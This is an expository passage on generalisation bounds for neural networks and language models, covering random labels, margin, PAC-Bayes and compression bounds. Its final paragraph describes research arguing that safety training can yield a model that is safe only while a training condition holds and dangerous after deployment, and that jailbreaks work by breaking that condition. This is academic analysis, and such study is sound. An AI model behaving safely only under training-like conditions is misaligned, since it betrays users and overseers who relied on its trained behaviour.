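In the running example, the bound and the true gap both fall like n^(−1/2), so more data eventually makes the bound informative but leaves the ratio between them unchanged. If the bound is C times the true gap, reaching a given value takes C² times as much data for the bound as for the gap.

| Source of looseness | Factor | Extra data to compensate |
|---|---|---|
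| Constants in the running example | 111 | 12,288 times |
| L instead of the root-mean-square distance, d = 10 | 6.3 | 40 times |
| The same, d = 100 | 58 | 3,400 times |
| Rescaling a network's layers by λ = 10 | 50 | 2,500 times |

The constants and the factor for d = 10 multiply, so the chained bound would need 491,520 times as many data points, about 5 × 10¹¹ in total, to fall to 0.0063. Better proofs can reduce the constants, and a better distance removes the dependence on d, without more data.

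When a bound shrinks more slowly than the true value, the ratio of the bound to the true value grows with the sample size. For least squares with noisy labels, the global bound on the excess risk is 0.054 at a million data points, 5,400 times the true value of 0.00001. At 100 million points, the bound is 0.0054 and the true value is 0.0000001, so the ratio is 54,000. Localisation corrects the rate at which the bound shrinks.

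More data does reduce errors in lower-order terms, though sometimes slowly. For the heavier-tailed inputs above, the largest data point's contribution to Λₙ² falls like n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as much data.

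## What the bounds say about trained neural networks

For k parameters in a unit ball, the chained bound on the expected largest gap is proportional to √(E L²) √(k/n). It is small when there are many more data points than parameters and the local Lipschitz constant L has a small second moment. Image classifiers often fail the first condition. A small version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, has 33 parameters per image, so √(k/n) is 5.7. Even with the smaller constant for a single chain, the bound is about 50 times the root mean square of L. As with diffusion models, the local Lipschitz condition alone gives a smaller limit, 2 E L. Reducing L lowers both limits, but the chained bound remains the larger of the two.

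### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether a better measure of complexity would show that the function class is small. They trained standard networks twice, once on the true CIFAR-10 labels and once on labels chosen at random from the ten categories. All four networks below reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels without weight decay or data augmentation.

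| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

When random labels replaced the true CIFAR-10 labels, Inception's gap between training and test accuracy rose from 14 to 90 percentage points, with the same images, architecture and optimiser. Networks that fit random labels also fit random signs, so their Rademacher complexity must be close to its maximum of 1. The complexity of the predictors does not depend on the labels, so the classical theorem gives the same useless bound for true and random labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of more than a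 million random labels from 1,000 categories. Weight decay did not stop Inception or the fully connected networks from fitting random CIFAR-10 labels, though AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d parameters can fit arbitrary labels on any n distinct inputs in d dimensions. They project the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, and give each hidden unit a threshold just below one of the projected points. The i-th point in order then activates only the first i units, so they can set the output weights one after another to match the labels. For CIFAR-10 this takes 103,072 parameters.

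*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if training could reach only a simple set of predictors, the gap between training and test error would be small even for random labels. Test error on random labels is unavoidably high, so training error would have to be high too. The observed training error is near zero, so the set of reachable predictors is not simple in this sense. But the experiment does not rule out a bound that depends on which predictor training has found, since such a bound can be small for true labels and large for random ones.

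### Bounds based on norms and margins

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove a bound of this type. The margin of a classifier on a labelled example is the output for the correct label minus the largest output for any other label. Let sᵢ be the largest singular value of the weight matrix of layer i (its spectral norm), and let bᵢ be the sum over the layer's units of the lengths of their incoming weight vectors. For a ReLU network with K layers, the spectral complexity is

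C = s₁s₂⋯s_K · (Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2).

With high probability, for all networks and all γ > 0 at once, the probability of a wrong label is at most the fraction of training points with margin below γ, plus a term of order

ρC ln W / (γ√n),

up to further logarithms and a deviation term. Here W is the largest layer width and ρ is the root-mean-square length of the training inputs. The number of parameters enters only through ln W. The inputs can have any size, and they affect the bound through a root mean square, like Lₙ in the bound for locally Lipschitz losses. The loss in the proof is a ramp between 0 and 1, so McDiarmid's inequality applies.

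The proof covers each layer's outputs with a method due to Bernard Maurey. A weight matrix of limited norm is a weighted average of matrices that each have a single nonzero entry. Averaging M of these, drawn at random according to their weights, gives an error of order 1/√M. An error of ε therefore takes about 1/ε² terms, each with at most about 2W² possible values, and the entropy is of order ln(2W²)/ε². The layers above multiply an error in one layer by at most the product of their spectral norms, so the entropy of the whole network is also of order 1/ε². This is the borderline case for Dudley's integral, and it adds a factor of ln n to the bound.

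In experiments with AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the product of spectral norms rose and fell with the generalisation gap, and was much larger for random labels than for true ones. It kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing by the margin removed this growth. The normalised margins also ranked data sets plausibly. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, looked easier than CIFAR-10, while CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, looked as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. This is evidence that the measure tracks difficulty, but the experiments compare margin distributions and do not produce a guaranteed error rate. Bartlett and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity in terms of the product of spectral norms, so no proof can remove that product for a class that limits only the spectral norms.

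More recent bounds cover transformers, the architecture behind language models. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, use an offset complexity, with a penalty on large excess losses, to bound the excess risk of ERM. For one layer with one attention head, their bound is

(2M/n)(1 + ln E N(ε)) + 8κε,

plus the approximation error. N(ε) is the covering number of the predictors on the sample, κ is the Lipschitz constant of the excess loss in the prediction, and M is 2κ times the sum of the largest possible target and the largest possible output. This main theorem assumes bounded inputs, and Li and colleagues extend the theory to sub-Gaussian and heavy-tailed ones.

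The excess risk cannot exceed M/2, so the bound, despite its fast 1/n rate, is informative only if n is more than four times the entropy. A transformer with more parameters than training sequences meets this condition only if its norms or ranks keep the entropy far below the parameter count. The fast rate is safest to rely on when the class contains the true regression function. Otherwise, ERM can converge as slowly as n^(−1/2), because a class of transformers is not convex.

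### Bounds that grow with the data set

The norms of trained weights can grow with the number of training examples, n. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, one image per step, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. As n grew, the test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least like n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew roughly like n. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues therefore grew at least like n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of 2.7 while the bounds rose by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds scaled better with n when the batches were larger.

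Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that uniform bounds themselves were the problem, and constructed examples in which every two-sided uniform bound fails. In the simplest example, each input has a few signal coordinates equal to 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The other D coordinates are noise, drawn from independent Gaussians with total variance 32. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each training point. Its signal weights are then 2nu and its noise weights are Σᵢ yᵢξᵢ, where ξᵢ is the noise in the i-th input.

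Take n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000. The classifier is right when y times its output is positive.

- On a new point, the signal contributes 4 to this product and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation about 1. The test error is about 0.00004.
- On a training point, the noise weights contain the point's own noise vector, which adds its squared length of about 32. The product is about 36.
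- If one reverses the sign of the noise in a training point, the product becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier is wrong.

So the classifier mislabels every point of the mirrored training set. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the mirrored set is as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform bound can fail on a fraction δ of samples, but for δ ≤ 1/4 it must still hold on both some sample and its mirror image. The classifier trained on that sample has empirical risk 1 on the mirror image and population risk almost 0, so the bound must be nearly 1. This is true even if the class contains only classifiers that training actually finds, all with tiny test error.

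A ReLU network showed the same behaviour. Nagarajan and Kolter drew points in 1,000 dimensions from two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1, one per class, and trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units. The test error fell like n^(−0.5). They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which gave another sample from the same distribution. The network mislabelled every point in this new sample, even when trained on 60,000 points. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a simple boundary with many tiny fluctuations around the training data. These fluctuations would hardly affect the test error but would make uniform bounds very loose.

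Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem concerns specific distributions and two-sided bounds, and they state that uniform bounds may still work for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes the theorem more broadly, as a proof that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning.

The restriction to two-sided bounds matters because the failure comes from an empirical risk far above the population risk, which makes the generalisation gap R − R̂ negative. In the example, R − R̂ is at most the test error of 0.00004 for every classifier that training finds, whatever sample is used to compute R̂. This does not yet give a useful bound, because restricting the class to these classifiers requires already knowing that they have low risk.

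### Uniform bounds for a different predictor or a smaller class

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply the uniform bound to a surrogate, a predictor close to the trained one but from a simpler class. In the example above, the surrogate can be the trained classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It has only a few parameters, so its gap is small, and its predictions differ from the trained classifier's on about 0.004% of new points. The trained classifier's risk is at most the surrogate's risk plus the fraction of points on which they disagree. That fraction has to be bounded separately, which is easy here because the noise weights are explicit, but much harder for a deep network.

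A one-sided bound can also fail. Lijia Zhou and colleagues studied linear regression with a few informative features and a very large number of uninformative ones with total variance λ. With more features than data points, many weight vectors interpolate, or fit the noisy training labels exactly. The risk of the shortest one still approaches its lowest possible value, the noise variance σ², if λ grows with n but more slowly. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that the largest one-sided gap over the ball containing this interpolator nevertheless tends to infinity, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves this in a footnote. The squared radius of the ball is about σ²n/λ, and in the worst direction the population and sample covariances differ by at least about √(λ/n). The product, σ²√(n/λ), grows without limit.

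The remedy is to consider only the interpolators in the ball. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, prove for Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ that, with high probability, every interpolator of norm at most B has

R(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) B² tr(Σ)/n,

where tr(Σ) is the total variance of the features and γ tends to zero. If Σ has a few large eigenvalues, one can leave them out of the trace, at a small cost in γ. The shortest interpolator has norm of about ‖θ⋆‖ + σ√(n/tr(Σ)), provided that the variance is spread over many more than n directions. Inserting this norm gives a risk of at most about

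(σ + ‖θ⋆‖ √(tr(Σ)/n))².

With σ = 1, ‖θ⋆‖ = 1, a million data points and a total variance of 10,000 in the uninformative features, the bound is 1.21. The training error is zero, and noise accounts for 1 of the 1.21. A constant factor of 2 in front of the bound would spoil the result, because the bound could then never fall below 2σ². Earlier bounds for interpolators had such constants, as well as logarithmic factors.

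Uniform bounds can explain harmless interpolation in at least one setting. The proof assumes a linear model with Gaussian inputs, but Koehler and colleagues expect the bound to hold more broadly.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, when there are more parameters than data points, no bound that depends only on the training set and the learned predictor can be tight for all distributions. This is because the same sample and predictor can arise from one distribution on which the predictor does well and another on which it does badly. In the same setting, if a training algorithm performs well on certain distributions, no bound that also uses the algorithm is tight on all of them. A useful bound therefore has to include some assumption about the data, such as the Gaussian inputs of Koehler and colleagues.

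### Information and chaining

One way to use the algorithm is to measure how much its output depends on the sample. Suppose that the gap itself has sub-Gaussian increments, and chain from the learned parameters θ̂ back to a fixed starting point. Let θ̂ᵢ be the point of the chain at level i. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality bounds the expected increment at this level by

2·2⁻ⁱD √(2 I(θ̂ᵢ; S)/n),

where D is the distance from the starting point to the farthest parameter and I(θ̂ᵢ; S) is the mutual information between θ̂ᵢ and the sample S. This is the maximal inequality with ln N replaced by the mutual information, which is never larger. The sum over levels is known as the chained mutual information bound, and Eugenio Clerico and colleagues extended the method to other measures of dependence in 2022.

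Without chaining, the bound contains the mutual information between θ̂ and the sample, which is typically infinite if θ̂ is a continuous function of the data. Chaining avoids this because each level has finitely many points and the finer levels have smaller weights. Chaining also gives faster rates for stable algorithms. If the learned parameters vary between samples by only about √(k/n), the coarse levels carry almost no information, and the sum is of order k/n instead of √(k/n). This is the right order for least squares, whose expected gap is about 2d/n = 0.00002 in the running example with noisy labels of variance 1. However, the theorem does not cover that example, because squared loss with Gaussian inputs does not have sub-Gaussian increments. For a deep network, nobody can compute the mutual information exactly, because it depends on the unknown data distribution.

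### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound concerns the average risk of a predictor drawn at random from a distribution Q, which one may choose after seeing the data. The price is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a prior P, which one has to fix in advance. For any fixed λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

E_Q R ≤ E_Q R̂ + (1/λ)[KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + ln E_P E exp(λ(R − R̂))].

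The last logarithm is infinite for some unbounded losses. But for a nonnegative loss with second moment at most M₂, Aminian's one-sided inequality limits it to λ²M₂/(2n). If KL(Q‖P) has the same value for every Q of interest, one can choose the best λ in advance, and the whole penalty becomes

√(2M₂ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / n).

In the running example with y = 0, let Q be uniform on a ball of radius 0.1 around θ and P uniform on the ball of radius 1.1 around the origin. The divergence is 10 ln 11 ≈ 24 for every θ in the unit ball, M₂ is 4.4, and the penalty at δ = 0.01 is 0.016.

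This limits the average gap of the predictors near θ. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) gives the exact term to add for the single predictor at the centre. The term is the generalisation gap of the difference between the loss at the centre and the average loss under Q, and it is small for smooth losses. In the running example, it is (0.01/12)(tr(Σ̂) − 10), typically about 0.000004. The bound for a single predictor is therefore still 0.016, about three times the largest gap's true average of 0.0053, whereas the contraction lemma with one-sided concentration gave 0.049. The paper's general theorem covers unbounded losses but requires each predictor's output to be bounded over the inputs. Gaussian inputs violate this condition, but the quadratic loss makes a direct calculation possible.

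For networks, P and Q are usually Gaussian. If they have the same variance s² in every coordinate and their centres are a distance r apart, the divergence is r²/(2s²). If random perturbations of the weights barely change a network's loss, s can be large, which makes the penalty small. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach in 2017 to compute non-vacuous bounds for networks with random weights. But if s stays fixed and the distance from initialisation grows like n^0.4, as in the MNIST experiments, the penalty falls only like n^(−0.1), and halving it takes about 1,000 times as much data. Nagarajan and Kolter also show that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in their constructed examples.

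### Compression bounds for language models

A union bound need not treat all predictors equally. If one assigns the failure probability δP(h) to predictor h, for weights P(h) that add up to at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every predictor with loss in an interval of length Δ satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

If the prior weight P(h) halves for each extra bit needed to describe h, a model that compresses to c bits has ln(1/P(h)) of about c ln 2. The number of parameters then affects the bound only through the compressed size, and the bound applies to the trained model itself, without randomly drawn network weights.

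Language models predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and their log loss has no upper limit. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, note that it also has no well-understood tail, and that a Lipschitz-type limit on the loss would grow exponentially with the number of layers. They change the model instead. The smoothed model mixes the original prediction with a uniform guess over the vocabulary of V tokens:

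p_smooth = (1 − α) p + α/V.

Smoothing a language model by mixing its predictions with a uniform distribution over its V tokens, given weight α, limits the loss on any token to log₂(V/α) bits. It raises the loss by at most −log₂(1 − α) bits. For V = 50,000 and α = 0.1, the loss on a token is at most about 18.9 bits, and the increase from smoothing is at most about 0.15 bits. The bound then applies to the full log loss of this slightly different model, whereas truncating the loss leaves an unknown risk above the cutoff.

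Tokens in a text depend on one another, so Lotfi and colleagues take whole documents as the independent data points, which requires extreme compression. For example, with eight million documents and a Δ of 19 bits, keeping the penalty below 5 bits per token means compressing the model to about 1.6 million bits, or 0.002 bits per parameter for a model with 800 million parameters. Lotfi and colleagues reach such sizes by training only a small number of coordinates, which a fixed random map turns into low-rank changes to randomly initialised weights. The bounds are better than random guessing for models with over 800 million parameters, and they improve with model size. But Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, point out that compression this extreme severely degrades the model's performance.

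*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) treats each token, rather than each document, as a data point. The bound compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the preceding text. Because these differences are martingale differences, Azuma's inequality applies even if they are dependent. It gives a penalty of about Δ√(C/2), where C is the model's compressed size in nats divided by the number of tokens.

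Finzi and colleagues replace Azuma's inequality, which uses only the range of the loss, with a version of Freedman's, which also uses its variation. The penalty becomes ΔC + Σ√C. Σ measures how far the losses stray from their expected values under the model's own predictions, so it can be computed from the training data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a typical training budget, and 3 bits per parameter, C is about 1/9. They estimate the parts of the bound as follows, in nats per token.

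| Part of the bound | Size |
|---|---|
| C ln V, for the range of the loss | 1.22 |
| Σ√C, for its variation | 0.03 |
| Smoothing | 0.47 |
| Loss of accuracy from storing weights in 3 bits | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.8 |

Azuma's inequality would give about 3.1 nats from the range of the loss alone. The training loss is about 2 nats, and the bound guarantees a loss of at most 3.8, compared with 10.8 for random guessing. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 nats to choosing among 45. The bound is therefore informative, but the gap it allows is far larger than the observed gap, which Finzi and colleagues describe as extremely small when training passes over the data only once or a few times.

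C is smaller for models trained on more tokens per parameter. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same formula gives about 0.37 nats if the accuracy lost to 3-bit storage stays the same. Finzi and colleagues predict that the bound improves with scale at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, because larger models have losses that vary less and they lose less accuracy when compressed. They evaluated the components of the bound on the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters.

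### Why training finds a good predictor at all

A compression bound guarantees a small gap for a model that has a short description, but it does not explain why such a model fits real text well. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that all of statistical learning theory has the same omission. Adding one fixed function f to every predictor in a class leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged, because Σᵢ σᵢf(xᵢ) is the same for every predictor and averages to zero. The complexity therefore depends on the size of the class, not on which functions it contains.

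Their example uses functions on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. The observed values are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The function x fits these values and predicts f(0) = 0, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits them and predicts f(0) = 9. The first belongs to the class of linear functions a₁x + a₀, and the second to the class of functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each class contains 361 functions, so a union bound gives both the same guarantee.

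To justify preferring the first, Ebtekar and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a mixture of all computer programs, weighted towards shorter ones. They give the programs all the information the learner already has. The mixture's log loss then exceeds that of any rival by at most a constant plus the additional information about the data that the rival's code contains. No computer can compute the mixture exactly, and the guarantee holds for log loss but not for the 0–1 loss.

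The philosophical foundation is disputed. Ebtekar and colleagues list Simon McGregor, Daniel Herrmann, Neth and Tom Sterkenburg as critics of Solomonoff induction as a standard for inductive reasoning. A central difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by including the learner's existing information, which makes the preference for shorter programs relative to what the learner can access. Whether trained networks behave like such a mixture is an empirical question, and they call the evidence preliminary. This evidence includes a proof that random weights in a wide network disproportionately often produce functions that a much narrower network could also compute. If something similar holds for gradient descent, it would help explain why compression bounds work on real data and why the same networks have large generalisation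 gaps on random labels.

### When the data change after training

All these bounds compare the training error with the error on new data from the same distribution. A held-out test set also assumes that new data come from the same distribution, but it measures the error of one trained network far more precisely. With 10,000 test images that played no part in training, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99% confidence that the true error rate exceeds the test error by at most 1.5 percentage points. The bounds are useful mainly for explaining why training works, or when no data can be spared for a test set.

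Neither method covers a change in the distribution between training and deployment. In the running example, if the inputs become twice as long after deployment, the risk of a predictor with norm 1 rises from 1 to 4. The bound of 0.016 on the gap stays the same because it depends only on the training distribution. If the inputs instead shift by 3 in the direction of θ, the risk rises to 10. Importance weighting can correct for a known shift, but here the weights have second moment e⁹ ≈ 8,100, so the effective sample size falls from a million to about 120.

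The token-level bounds for language models are even narrower in scope. They bound the loss averaged over the contexts in the training text, with only the next token drawn afresh. They therefore don't cover new contexts, such as a user's prompt or the context during a long answer, most of which is the model's own earlier output.

Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to safety training. Let E be any condition that holds throughout training but not after deployment, and call a response "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in the training data is also saferous, so the data fit a model that has learned to be saferous as well as one that has learned to be safe. Both can have zero training error and zero risk on the training distribution. Ebtekar and colleagues interpret most jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) as ways of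 making such a condition fail.
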